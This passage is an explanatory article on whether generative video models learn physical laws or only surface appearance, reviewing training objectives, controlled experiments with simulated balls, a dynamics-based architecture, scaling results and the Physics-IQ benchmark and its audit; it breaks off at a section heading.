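# Physical dynamics versus surface appearance in generative video models: falling and colliding bodies, fluids and electromagnetism

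## What would it mean for a video generator to learn physics rather than appearance?

A generative video model is a neural network that turns a text description, a still picture or a short piece of footage into a new video clip. Its clips of a ball rolling off a table or milk spreading through coffee often look like camera recordings. In a real recording, forces such as gravity, contact forces and pressure cause the motion, and a rule links the condition of the scene at one moment to its condition at the next. That rule is the dynamics of the scene. The scene's appearance is how it looks in a frame or clip, including colours, textures, shapes and typical motion. A clip can have the right appearance and the wrong dynamics, for instance when a stone drops along a smooth, convincing path at a third of the real rate.

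The difference matters most where people want to use the clips as predictions. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026), for example, presents a family of models that generate video as training data for robots and, in the longer term, as training environments. A robot that trains in an environment where objects fall at the wrong rate learns the wrong timing.

### From noise to a clip

Most current generators share one design. *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a controlled study of training data for video models, adopts it as the standard recipe of deployed systems. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's open Wan models, describes it in detail.

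A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), first compresses the clip into a form called the latent. Wan's VAE encodes the first frame on its own, packs each later group of four frames into one, and shrinks height and width eightfold. It stores 16 numbers at each remaining position, where the video had three colour values. This reduces an 81-frame clip of 1280 by 720 pixels from about 224 million numbers to about 4.8 million. The VAE learns by decoding the latent and comparing the result with the original clip, both pixel by pixel and by perceptual similarity. In the last stage of training, an adversarial loss also rewards output that a second network cannot tell from real video. None of these losses includes a term for velocity, force or mass.

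The generator proper works on latents. Each training step takes a real latent x₁, draws an equally large array of random noise x₀, picks a number s between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

xₛ = s·x₁ + (1 − s)·x₀

A diffusion transformer (DiT), a network that processes the latent as a long sequence of small patches, receives this blend together with s and the conditions c, such as an encoded caption. Its output u is a guess at the direction from the noise to the real clip. The training objective, flow matching, is the mean squared error of that guess:

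loss = average of ‖u(xₛ, c, s) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

To generate a clip, the sampler starts from pure noise and updates it in small steps (typically around 50 for Wan) along the predicted direction. The VAE's decoder then turns the final latent into video.

The variable s measures how much noise remains, not time in the video, and the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two. A numerical simulator computes each moment from the one before, whereas a DiT of this kind denoises all the frames of a clip together. In *Cosmos 3*, every noisy patch can draw on every other, including those in later frames. The procedure does not force causes to come before effects. Long videos are a partial exception, since many systems build them as a rollout, in which each successive window starts from the model's own earlier output.

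A video generator can be conditioned on frames, captions or actions. *Cosmos 3* places noise-free latent frames before the noisy ones. With one noise-free frame, the model does image-to-video generation; with several, it continues a video; with none, it generates video from the caption alone. It also accepts actions as input, such as the movement of a robot's gripper. Nvidia defines actions as causal variables that change the state of the world.

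### A pendulum and its picture

Take a lamp on a rigid rod that hangs from a ceiling. Two numbers make up its state at any moment, the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. Its law is a pair of equations, here in the form that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, use for a lamp in an earthquake:

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −(g/L)·sin θ − 2ζ·√(g/L)·ω − (a/L)·cos θ

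Here g is the acceleration of gravity, L the effective length of the pendulum, ζ a small damping constant and a the sideways acceleration of the ceiling. Anyone who knows the current θ and ω and all future values of a can compute the pendulum's future motion. If z is the state, the equations have the general form dz/dt = F(z), or dz/dt = F(z, a) when an external force acts on the system.

A renderer R then turns the state into a picture. A point on the lamp at distance D from the pivot lies D·sin θ to the side of it and D·(1 − cos θ) above its lowest position, and R also supplies the lamp's colour, the light and the wallpaper. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, a study of video models trained on simulated mechanics, describes a physically coherent video as one in which each state follows from the last by a small step of F and each frame is R applied to a state. The video model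 receives only the frames. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), also treats a video generator as a transition function plus a renderer, but adds that the state is implicit and that in practice the network is one undivided mapping from input to video, so no part of the architecture is set aside for z or F.

An intervention changes one cause and holds everything else fixed. Shaking the ceiling or lengthening the rod changes the output of F, so the motion should change by a definite amount. Repainting the lamp changes only R, so the motion should stay the same. A model that has learned appearance rather than physics can get the motion wrong in the first case or alter it in the second.

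The renderer also discards information. Suppose a video runs at 24 frames per second and one frame shows the lamp at 20° on a one-metre pendulum with negligible friction. If somebody has just let go of the lamp, the next frame will show it at 19.8°. If it is partway through a swing that reaches 40°, it is moving at about 106° per second, and the next frame will show it at 24.2° or 15.4°, depending on its direction. The first frame is the same in all three cases, but a second frame distinguishes them, because the change in pose gives the velocity.

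What a test gives the model therefore matters a great deal. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues gave up to three seconds of video to the models that accept it and a single frame to the others, including OpenAI's Sora. A caption determines even less than a frame does, because one caption fits many physically distinct trajectories. *NEWTON* (2026), a system that plans physical detail before generating, starts from this observation. Even several frames can leave the outcome undetermined, for example when a ball and the gap in front of it differ in width by about a pixel.

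### What the training objective settles

Neither θ nor g appears in the flow-matching loss. It does not follow that the loss is indifferent to physics. Under squared error the best guess is always the mean, so the function that minimises the loss is a conditional average:

u*(x, c, s) = average of (x₁ − x₀) over all clips and noises compatible with x and c

*How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?* (2024) derives this by setting the gradient of the loss to zero. The averaging does not blur the finished clip. At the start of sampling, many clips are compatible with the noise, and the direction is an average over them. As the noise falls, fewer clips remain compatible, until the sampler ends at one. It produces each kind of clip as often as that kind occurs in the training distribution.

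If the conditions consist of one frame of the lamp at 20°, the ideal model produces each of the three futures about as often as the training videos do. If they include enough earlier frames to give ω, together with the motion of the ceiling, only one future remains, and averaging over one future returns that future. Li and colleagues conclude that where the conditions determine what happens next, the minimiser follows the dynamics of the training videos. A loss that contains no physics can therefore push a model towards correct motion.

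*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), a study of what video models encode internally, argues more pessimistically that realism requires only trajectories statistically similar to those in training, and that nothing in the objective pushes the model to recover physical laws. The first claim is right, but the second goes slightly too far, since any departure from the true trajectory raises the loss on the conditions that training covers. The increase can be small when the object occupies few pixels, as a thin lamp does. Li and colleagues weighted the foreground more heavily than the background, at 0.7 to 0.3.

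The real gap opens because training sets are finite. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, write out the exact minimiser for n training samples x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ⁿ⁾, leaving conditions aside:

û(x, s) = Σᵢ λᵢ(x, s) · (x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x)/(1 − s)

The weights λᵢ are positive, sum to one, and are largest for the training samples most likely to have produced the noisy input x. As s approaches 1, nearly all the weight falls on a single sample, and the path ends at that sample. A network that minimised the loss perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training data.

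The training loss does not constrain a video generator's output for conditions absent from the training data. Suppose no training clip opens with a hanging lamp at 75°. The loss then contains no term for that opening, so two networks that agree on every training condition have the same loss, however much they differ at 75°. One might have the pendulum equation built into its weights and the other a very large table of clips.

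Real models produce new clips, so something must keep them from matching the exact minimiser of the training loss, which only copies training examples. Bertrand and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on 10 to 10,000 small photographs. With 10, the network matched the minimiser closely and copied the photographs. From about 3,000 upwards it could no longer match the minimiser, and its output moved away from the training images. They also built a hybrid that followed the minimiser for the first part of sampling and the trained network for the rest. Switching at s = 0.2 still gave new images, while switching at 0.4 gave near-copies, so the novelty arises early in sampling, while the picture is still mostly noise.

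Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, sort the proposed explanations for why large models do not memorise into limited network capacity, side effects of the optimiser, and biases of the architecture. They argue that the reason is mostly early stopping, because the training time needed to start memorising grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. They regard what a network learns before that point as an open question. They also separate novelty (the output is not a copy) from fidelity (the output fits the true distribution). This distinction is useful for video because a generated lamp that swings in a new room with the wrong period has novelty but not fidelity. The experiments used still images, however, so they provide little direct evidence about motion.

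### Replay, interpolation or rule

A trained generator could be doing any of three things when it animates the lamp. It could copy the motion of the nearest training example while changing its appearance. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* calls this case-based imitation and reports it for simulated balls outside the training range. It could also interpolate, blending neighbouring examples into an intermediate one. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) cites results that point this way, in which a smoothed version of the exact flow field led image models to fill in between clusters of training data. Or it could apply a rule that holds under conditions absent from its training data and when someone alters the causes.

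These strategies are hard to tell apart inside the training range. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a full swing when it swings wider. Suppose a model was trained only on one-metre pendulums at amplitudes of 20° and 40°, where a full swing takes 2.02 and 2.07 seconds. The table gives the period each strategy would produce at two new amplitudes.

| Strategy | Released at 30° | Released at 90° |
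|---|---|---|
| Replay the nearest case | 2.02 or 2.07 s | 2.07 s |
| Straight line through the known cases | 2.05 s | 2.19 s |
| Pendulum law | 2.04 s | 2.37 s |

At 24 frames per second, a frame lasts 0.042 seconds. At 30°, all the answers agree to within one frame per swing, and no viewer would notice the difference. At 90°, replay is seven frames too fast on every swing, and the straight line is more than four frames too fast. Low error on cases like those in training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a rule. The informative tests go outside the training range or change a cause partway through. Li and colleagues, who shook the lamp's support and then altered the shaking, count a law as learned when the response obeys it on unseen cases, however the network represents it. This behavioural standard seems right for anybody who wants to use the output. It also means that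 a model may have learned a law over only part of the range, following it up to 60° but not at 90°.

### The argument over world simulators

The public dispute dates from February 2024, when OpenAI introduced its video model Sora. In *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the company described scaling up such models as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". As evidence, it cited abilities that nobody had designed in and that it attributed to scale. Objects stayed consistent in three dimensions as the camera moved and often persisted while hidden from view, a painter's strokes remained on the canvas, and the model could render Minecraft while also controlling the player. OpenAI conceded in the same report that Sora did not model glass shattering correctly and that eating did not always change the food.

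Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of such claims, replied in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”* with examples of levitating chairs and glasses that leap into the air, and summed the model up as "Image prediction, not physics." Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, objected to the method itself. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* reports his argument that sensory input is continuous and high-dimensional, and its future is too uncertain to predict pixel by pixel, so a world model should predict in a more abstract space. In a post that the headset maker VIVE reproduced on its blog, LeCun added that there are very many plausible videos and a generator needs to produce only one of them to succeed.

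LeCun's last point is strong against clips made from a text prompt, where almost any fall is acceptable, but it weakens as the conditions become more specific. If the model is given two seconds of a swinging lamp and the full motion of the ceiling, there is practically only one correct continuation.

Motamed and colleagues set out the more general arguments on each side. Proponents argue that reliably predicting the next frame requires some grasp of how things move and fall, and that language models gained wide abilities from the equally simple task of predicting the next word. Sceptics answer that a model that only watches cannot intervene, so it cannot separate causes from correlations, and that common patterns in a vast training set are enough for realism. If every long pendulum in the training videos is red, for example, the footage alone cannot show whether length or colour slows the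 swing. But video also records people's interventions, such as someone shortening a string or shaking a table. The problem therefore seems to depend more on which causes vary independently in the data, and how visibly, than on the fact that the model only watches.

In *Sora 2*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI says that when a player missed a basketball shot, earlier systems would teleport the ball to the hoop, whereas the new one lets it rebound off the backboard. The company describes the new model as better, though still imperfect, at obeying physical laws. A rebound is the right kind of event, but it takes a measurement to tell whether the ball leaves the backboard at the speed and angle that the collision dictates.

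## Does more training video produce general laws or better interpolation?

OpenAI's argument for world simulators rests on scale, so one can test it by enlarging the training set and the model and seeing whether the physics improves. With internet video, the result would be hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows which motions the training clips already cover. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues at ByteDance Research, Tsinghua University and the Technion avoided this problem by simulating all the clips from which their generators learned motion.

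### Three kinds of motion, up to three million clips

The clips came from Box2D, a two-dimensional rigid-body simulator. Each showed one or two coloured balls on a plain background for 32 frames, at 128 by 128 pixels. In uniform motion, a ball crosses the frame at constant speed. In a collision, two balls of different sizes meet head-on and rebound without losing energy. In parabolic motion, a ball with some sideways speed falls under constant gravity. All balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest.

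The training clips showed balls with radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in a world ten units wide. The in-distribution test used new combinations of values from those ranges. The out-of-distribution test used smaller (0.3 to 0.6) and larger (1.5 to 2.0) radii, and lower (0 to 0.8) and higher (4.5 to 6.0) speeds. The same laws hold in both tests, so a model that had learned them should do about equally well on each.

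Kang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers from scratch in three main sizes, DiT-S (22.5 million parameters), DiT-B (89.5 million) and DiT-L (310 million), on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. They scored a generated clip by locating each ball from its coloured pixels, computing its velocity from frame to frame, and averaging the absolute difference from the simulator's velocity. Passing real uniform-motion clips through the video-compressing VAE raised the error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105, so the VAE was not what limited accuracy.

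Larger models and more data reduced error inside the training range. In uniform motion, DiT-S trained on 30,000 clips had a velocity error of 0.022, and DiT-L trained on 3 million had 0.012. Real clips measured the same way have an error of 0.010, because positions read from coarse pixels are never exact, so almost no further improvement was possible. Outside the training range, the same DiT-L had an error of 0.427, about 35 times larger. More data did not consistently reduce this error. DiT-B's was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. DiT-XL, a still larger model with 456 million parameters, did no better outside the range.

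An error of 0.427 is large, but copying speeds from the training data would probably produce a larger one. A model that always replaced an unfamiliar speed with the nearest one in its training range would average an error of about 1.0 on those clips, assuming an even spread of test speeds. Its error over the whole test set would be about 0.7 if a third of the clips had an unfamiliar radius but a familiar speed. The models seem to have kept only part of the speed they were given.

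The difficulty does not seem to be reading the speed from pixels. In a variant of the collision experiment, Kang and colleagues also gave DiT-B the initial state as numbers or as a written description. Neither helped inside the training range. Outside it, the error rose slightly with the numbers and much more with the text.

### Gaps inside the training range

Testing on values outside the training range is demanding, so the next experiments removed values from the middle of the range. In the most extreme case, all 200,000 uniform-motion training clips had speeds either between 1.0 and 1.25 or between 3.75 and 4.0. When the opening frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of these two ranges, which breaks the law of inertia. With a narrower gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. Adding back a small part of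 the missing range also helped, even with the total number of clips unchanged.

For collisions, the team cut square holes out of the plane formed by the two balls' initial speeds. Even when a hole was very large, errors stayed close to the in-distribution level inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the region that a rubber band stretched around all the training points would enclose. Errors outside the hull were large.

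The two experiments do not fit together perfectly, because the uniform-motion model failed at speeds between 1.25 and 3.75, which also lie inside the hull of the two training groups. Being inside the hull is not enough, so the density of the data around the test point must matter as well. Both results are still consistent with interpolation. A model that had learned "an undisturbed ball keeps its speed" would have no trouble with a speed of 2.5, however wide the gap.

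### Slow balls that turn round

If a model relies on case-based imitation, adding misleading training examples should change its errors. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and another on the same clips plus their mirror images, in which the balls move left. They then tested both models on slower balls, at 1.0 to 2.5, moving right.

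The model trained without mirrored clips made the slow balls too fast, but they always moved right. The model trained with mirrored clips sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the opening frames, though nothing in the scene could have turned it round. The team's explanation is that a mirrored clip was sometimes the closest match. That doesn't quite hold for velocity, since a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. But a ball at speed 1.0 shifts only about two and a half pixels over the three opening frames, so its direction is hard to detect, and a model that matches pictures could plausibly get it wrong now and then.

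The next tests examined which features determine the match with the training data. In one, the training set contained only red balls and blue squares, all in uniform motion, and the test clips started with a blue ball. The model had never seen a blue ball, and it could stay closest to its training data by changing either the colour or the shape. In all 1,400 test cases of this kind, the colour stayed and the shape changed, so the blue ball turned into a blue square. Similar tests of every pair of features ranked them, from most to least stable, as colour, size, velocity and shape.

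The colour and velocity pair matters most for physics. After training on slow red balls and fast blue balls, the model sped up a slow blue ball well beyond the speed in its opening frames, but no ball changed colour. Colour has no effect on inertia. A control experiment with only red balls produced accurate speeds and sizes throughout, so the accidental link between colour and speed in the training set caused the error. A generator trained on real footage will learn many such links.

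Kang and colleagues think the order reflects how many pixel values each change would alter. Recolouring a ball changes every pixel on its surface, whereas making it square changes only the corners. They tested the idea by replacing the square with a ring, which takes more pixel changes to turn into a ball because the hole has to be filled. The order no longer held, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. The order is therefore not general to video models, although it stayed the same with the VAE of a different system, CogVideo. The pixel explanation seems more useful because it also covers the ring.

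### New combinations of familiar objects

Much everyday novelty comes from familiar things in new arrangements rather than from unfamiliar speeds, and more training video helped a great deal with this kind of novelty. Kang and colleagues tested it with PHYRE, a two-dimensional puzzle simulator in which objects fall, roll and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other object types, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations, or templates. They held out ten templates and trained DiT-XL on 6, 30 or 60 of the rest, with 100,000 clips per template. Ten people judged, on first impression, whether each generated clip obeyed physics.

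| Training set | Abnormal clips, familiar templates | Abnormal clips, new templates |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL, 6 templates | 3% | 67% |
| DiT-XL, 30 templates | 3% | 18% |
| DiT-XL, 60 templates | 2% | 10% |
| DiT-B, 60 templates | 3% | 24% |

The six templates already contained every pairwise interaction between the eight object types, yet the model still failed on two thirds of the new scenes. The larger training sets fixed most of these failures, and a larger model also helped, as the DiT-B row shows. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add more varied combinations rather than just more clips. That is plausible, but this experiment cannot separate the two effects, because the number of clips also rose tenfold, from 600,000 to 6 million. First impressions are also a lenient measure, because a judge will notice a ball that vanishes or a bar that breaks and rejoins, as happened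 in most of the abnormal clips, but not a ball that falls 10% too slowly.

Smaller tests showed how this recombination works. One model was trained on two kinds of clip: a blue square sliding while a red ball stood still, and a red ball bouncing off a wall while a blue square stood still. It then correctly generated both moving at once. A similar model joined events in sequence, so that two balls collided and one then rebounded from a wall. But when the bounce clips in the training set contained no red ball, the red ball in the generated clip sometimes disappeared after the collision. This suggests that the model was splicing together events from its training clips, along with the objects in them.

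### How far the result reaches

For these models, more video of the same kind improved interpolation and more varied video improved recombination, but neither produced a rule that held outside the training range. The study controlled its data closely, but those data look little like real footage. The models are tiny next to commercial generators with billions of parameters, and they trained only on simple shapes within deliberately narrow ranges of speed and size. Internet footage covers far more speeds, sizes and viewpoints, so a test that counts as extrapolation for DiT-L might be interpolation for a large generator.

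The team did test one pretrained model, Stable Video Diffusion, an open model trained on internet video. After fine-tuning on the uniform-motion clips, its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside, both higher than for DiT-B trained from scratch (0.014 and 0.358). They attribute this to the difference between internet footage and clips of bare coloured balls. The result is evidence that general pretraining does not automatically teach a model inertia, but it covers one older model on one task, and fine-tuning on such narrow data could have damaged whatever the model had already learned.

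Rules that agree at the training speeds but differ at other speeds have the same training loss, so the loss cannot determine which one the model learns. The experiment therefore shows how a standard diffusion transformer predicts motion at speeds it was not trained on, but not whether a different network would predict it better.

### Building inertia into the network

*Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with a design called Latent Dynamics Reasoning (LDR). LDR computes how its latent representation changes and adds up the changes one frame at a time, as a simple physics engine would, instead of generating all the future frames together.

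An encoder first turns each of the three given frames into a short list of coordinates. For every channel of a convolutional network, the list records the centre and spread of the activity in the image, which follows the position and size of an object and drops most of its texture. Write q for this latent, v for its change from one frame to the next, and w for the change in v. The three given frames fix the starting values of v and w by subtraction. Each further frame t then takes three steps:

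wₜ₋₂ = wₜ₋₃ + f(vₜ₋₃, qₜ₋₃)

vₜ₋₁ = vₜ₋₂ + wₜ₋₂

qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁

Only f, a small neural network, is learned. The additions are fixed. A decoder then produces the picture by warping the last given frame to match the new coordinates.

The benchmark uses the simulator from *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* and adds two tasks to the original three. In the bouncing task, a ball loses energy each time it hits the ground. In the looming task, a moving ball also grows or shrinks at a steady rate. Training speeds run from 1 to 4, and the out-of-distribution speeds extend from 0.05 to 6. The score is the error in the ball's position, and the gap is the out-of-distribution error minus the in-distribution error. The baseline is a DiT-S trained on the same clips.

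If f always returns zero, w never changes and the latent moves with constant acceleration. That is correct for uniform motion, where the acceleration is zero, and for parabolic motion and steady growth. In the other two tasks, f has to learn to supply a sudden kick at the moment of contact. The table gives the gaps for models trained on one task at a time, at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Task | What f must supply | Gap, DiT-S | Gap, LDR |
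|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform motion | nothing | 0.624 | 0.003 |
| Parabola | nothing | 0.383 | 0.009 |
| Looming | nothing | 0.179 | 0.006 |
| Bouncing | a kick at each rebound | 0.179 | 0.018 |
| Collision | a kick when the balls meet | 0.134 | 0.027 |

Averaged over the five tasks, the gap is 0.300 for the baseline and 0.013 for LDR, a ratio of about 24. The ratio is about 28 when one model learns all five tasks together. LDR's gaps are smallest on exactly the tasks where the fixed additions already contain the law. On these tasks, LDR read the initial speed and acceleration off the given frames and did not have to learn that they persist. Li, Liu and colleagues similarly attribute the small effect of unfamiliar speeds to the model measuring the low-order dynamics rather than learning them.

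The ablations support the same conclusion. Removing the additions, so that a network predicts each change of the latent directly, raised the average gap from 0.013 to 0.168. Keeping the additions but replacing the coordinates with the ordinary VAE latent raised it to 0.090, still well below the baseline's 0.300. In joint training, the version without the additions failed even inside the training range, for example by pulling balls downward when they should have moved horizontally.

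Most of LDR's extrapolation therefore comes from its built-in structure, but f also learned something about contact that carried over to new speeds and sizes. In the frames after a collision, LDR's gap was 0.041, compared with 0.263 for the baseline. The paper's claim that LDR is the first video world model to extrapolate learned dynamics fits these collisions much better than uniform motion.

The headline ratio also needs some care because it divides one difference by another, much smaller one. The out-of-distribution errors themselves differ by a factor of about 6.5 (0.369 against 0.057), and at 128 by 128 pixels with joint training, the ratio of the gaps falls to 5.1. The comparison uses a single training run per model and the smallest DiT, which trained for 10,000 to 20,000 steps, whereas Kang and colleagues used 100,000. These limitations do not undermine the direction of the result,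 since longer training and larger models did not help diffusion transformers outside the training range in the earlier study.

LDR can also animate things it has never seen. After training only on red balls moving from left to right, it correctly moved a blue square from right to left, even though the colour and shape effects described above suggested it would struggle. This is largely because the warping decoder copies the object's appearance from the given frame instead of generating it. But this design makes LDR less general. Its coordinates cannot represent a colour that changes over time, and Li, Liu and colleagues expect them to be too crude for rich scenes. Smoke, cloth or a breaking glass, for example, would be hard to describe as a few moving centres.

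Physics can also be added after training. *Least-Action-Guided Diffusion for Physical Extrapolation* (Yang, Bin and colleagues, 2026) does this for trajectories and flow fields, not video. For a condition outside the training range, such as free fall under a different gravitational strength, the diffusion model first generates a sample for the nearest condition covered by its training. An optimiser then adjusts the sample until it satisfies the principle of least action, under which small deviations from the true path leave a quantity called the action unchanged to first order. This method extrapolated better than networks that used the equations only during training. But the user must know the law and write it down for the new condition, a step that a video generator would ideally make unnecessary.

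### Do larger pretrained models do better?

LDR changes the network itself, while most developers have relied on making networks bigger. The evidence on whether size helps large pretrained generators is conflicting, partly because the tests measure different things.

The most favourable evidence comes from human judgements. For *PhyWorldBench*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,050 prompts in ten categories, from linear motion to human movement. Annotators judged whether each clip showed the requested event and the physical phenomena that should accompany it. The researchers compared two sizes each of Nvidia's Cosmos and of CogVideoX, and concluded that larger models consistently do better on basic physics. On the basic physics prompts, the share of clips that passed the physics check rose from 24.3% for Cosmos 7B (7 billion parameters) to 26.8% for Cosmos 14B (14 billion), and from 24.7%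 for CogVideoX-2B to 26.6% for CogVideoX-1.5-5B.

These gains are small. The basic group has about 630 prompts, so a gain of 2.5 points is about 16 clips, roughly the difference chance could produce between two equally good models. On the more complex prompts, the larger Cosmos model met both criteria slightly less often than the smaller one (18.2% against 18.5%). The two CogVideoX models differ in version as well as size. The larger model did better on the physics check in all four comparisons on basic and complex prompts, so it probably has a slight advantage. But with twice the parameters, about three quarters of the basic clips still failed. Gu and colleagues also report that raising Open-Sora's sampling steps from 50 to 200 improved its results significantly, although the extra steps add computation but no knowledge.

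They also take poor results on "anti-physics" prompts as a sign of mimicry. Given a prompt for wine in a glass with reversed gravity, one model produced a nearly still picture of ordinary wine. All twelve models in the main comparison did worst on such prompts. This is weak evidence, because a model that had firmly learned gravity might also fail to reverse it. A sample of failed clips seems more telling, since the stronger generators were more likely to have avoided the difficult motion by freezing the scene. Freezing accounted for 34% of failures for Pika, the best model overall, and 4% for LTX-Video, one of the weakest. Better image quality can therefore hide the fact that the event never happens.

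In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) tested twelve video models without judging the clips they generate. They simulated pairs of videos that look alike except that one breaks a physical law, for example with a ball that bounces too high. They added the same noise to both and recorded which one the model denoised more accurately. A model that fits real physics should do better on the possible video. The error is the share of pairs in which it does not, so guessing gives 50%. Average error ranged from 60.8% for the worst model to 43.6% for the best, and it fell with model size and, more weakly, with the amount of training data.

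Size and architecture changed together in that list, so comparisons within a family are more informative. Wan 2.1 improved from 48.0% at 1.3 billion parameters to 43.8% at 14 billion, but CogVideoX worsened slightly, from 48.2% at 2 billion to 49.8% at 5 billion. The larger Wan did better on swinging pendulums (13.3% against 20.0%), but on falling balls the larger model did slightly worse in both families.

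That last detail agrees with the free-fall measurements in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2025), where balls fell even more slowly in Cosmos 14B than in Cosmos 2B. *Towards World Simulator* (Meng et al., 2025) likewise found that scaling up alone does not solve its benchmark of physical common sense, particularly in scenes with a lot of motion. All these comparisons involve models released by 2025, and none varies model size while holding the training data fixed, as the experiments with simulated balls did.

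These results conflict less than they first appear to, because they measure different things. Yes-or-no judgements mostly measure whether a video shows the right kind of event, which also improved with scale in the PHYRE scenes, while free-fall tests measure acceleration. The simulated-ball experiments cannot explain why large models get the acceleration wrong, because a ball dropped from a few metres is hardly outside the range of internet video.

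## How can a score tell correct motion from a convincing picture?

In the experiments with simulated balls, the simulator supplied the correct position of every ball in every frame, so errors were easy to measure. A clip from a commercial generator has no correct positions to compare against, so researchers film the same event, simulate it, show the clip to a vision-language model (VLM, a model that answers questions about images or video in text), or measure something in the clip that a law of physics fixes in advance. The choice of method can change how models rank. On the same 100 test scenes, Wan 2.2 comes first of eight on one score described below and sixth on another.

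### Comparing with a filmed experiment

For their benchmark Physics-IQ, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck standing in the middle, or a kettlebell dropping onto a pillow. They filmed each experiment twice under the same conditions with three fixed cameras, which gave 396 eight-second videos. Each model is given the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those seconds, usually with a caption, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

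Because the cameras do not move, a pixel that changes noticeably between frames indicates motion. The benchmark compares the moving pixels in the real and generated clips by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area that either covers. Spatial IoU pools the whole clip and measures where things moved. Spatiotemporal IoU compares the clips frame by frame, so it also measures when they moved. Weighted spatial IoU accounts for how much motion happened at each place, which distinguishes a pendulum that keeps returning from a ball that rolls past once. The fourth metric, mean squared error (MSE), compares pixel values and detects changes such as an object changing colour.

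Two takes of one experiment never match exactly, because friction and the release vary slightly. On average, their spatial IoU was 0.678 and their spatiotemporal IoU was 0.535. The final score therefore compares a model's results with those of the second take, and a model scores 100 if it matches the first take as closely as the second take does. The best of the eight original models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that receives several frames, scored 29.5. Sora, which received one frame, scored 10.0. By mid-2026 the highest score on the original benchmark had risen to 62.6.

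Motamed and colleagues also measured realism by showing a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pairs of clips, one real and one generated, and asking which was generated. It answered correctly for 55.6% of the Sora pairs, close to chance, and for 86.9% of the pairs from one version of Google's Lumiere. Sora was the most convincing model but had the lowest physics score. Across all eight models, realism and physics score were not significantly correlated (r = −0.46, p = 0.249).

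That result is weaker than it sounds. With only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about ±0.71 to be significant, so a moderate one in either direction could easily go unnoticed. Sora also lost points for reasons other than physics, since it often cut to a new shot when the prompt called for a static camera. Motamed and colleagues call their metrics proxies that do not directly quantify any physical phenomenon. Stable Video Diffusion, for instance, often invented objects and moved them implausibly, yet it scored about the same on spatial IoU as several better models.

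### What an audit changed

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark, with two of its original authors as advisers, and refined 57.6% of its samples. They judged 34.8% of the prompts unclear. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but the prompt doesn't specify the ball's speed, so a clip in which the ball stops short is a fair reading. The new prompt adds that the ball hits the duck. The team also found motion unrelated to the experiment in 29.8% of the videos. For example, when a mechanical grabber released a ball, the grabber's movement counted as motion that a model had to reproduce. The team froze such regions in the reference videos and rewrote every prompt to follow each developer's advice on prompting.

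They changed the formula too. The original score divides a model's average IoU over all experiments by the second takes' average. Suppose two takes of a chaotic experiment overlap with an IoU of 0.4, two takes of a predictable one with 0.9, and the average is 0.65. A generated clip exactly as good as a second take then earns 0.62 on the first experiment and 1.38 on the second. The new formula scores each clip n against its own second take:

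sₙ = ¼ · [ min(1, r/v for MSE) + sum of min(1, v/r) over the three IoUs ]

Here v is the value for the generated clip and r the value for the second take. No experiment can earn more than 1, and pixel error now affects the score much more than it did in the original formula. VideoPoet's average MSE was 0.010, against 0.002 for second takes. The original formula subtracts the difference, which lowers the score by only 0.8 points out of 100. Under the new formula, a clip with those two values would get 5 of the 25 points available for pixel error.

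Rädsch and colleagues then ran six newer models through both versions. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.46, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. Four of the fifteen pairs of models swapped places. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video, a commercial model, fell from fourth to last. Better prompts and cleaner references changed the order, while the new formula on its own raised every score and left the order unchanged. With the new prompts alone, Sora 2 rose from 12.7 to 25.3 on the original score, largely because its camera stopped wandering, while Wan 2.2 dropped slightly, from 35.4 to 33.5. Cleaning the references lowered every model's score, and Wan's the most.

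A model's score can therefore double without the model getting any better at physics. The audit removes many such confounds, but a low score can still come from a wrong trajectory, camera drift or a hand that the model added reaching into the scene, and the total does not distinguish between these causes.

### Comparing with a simulation

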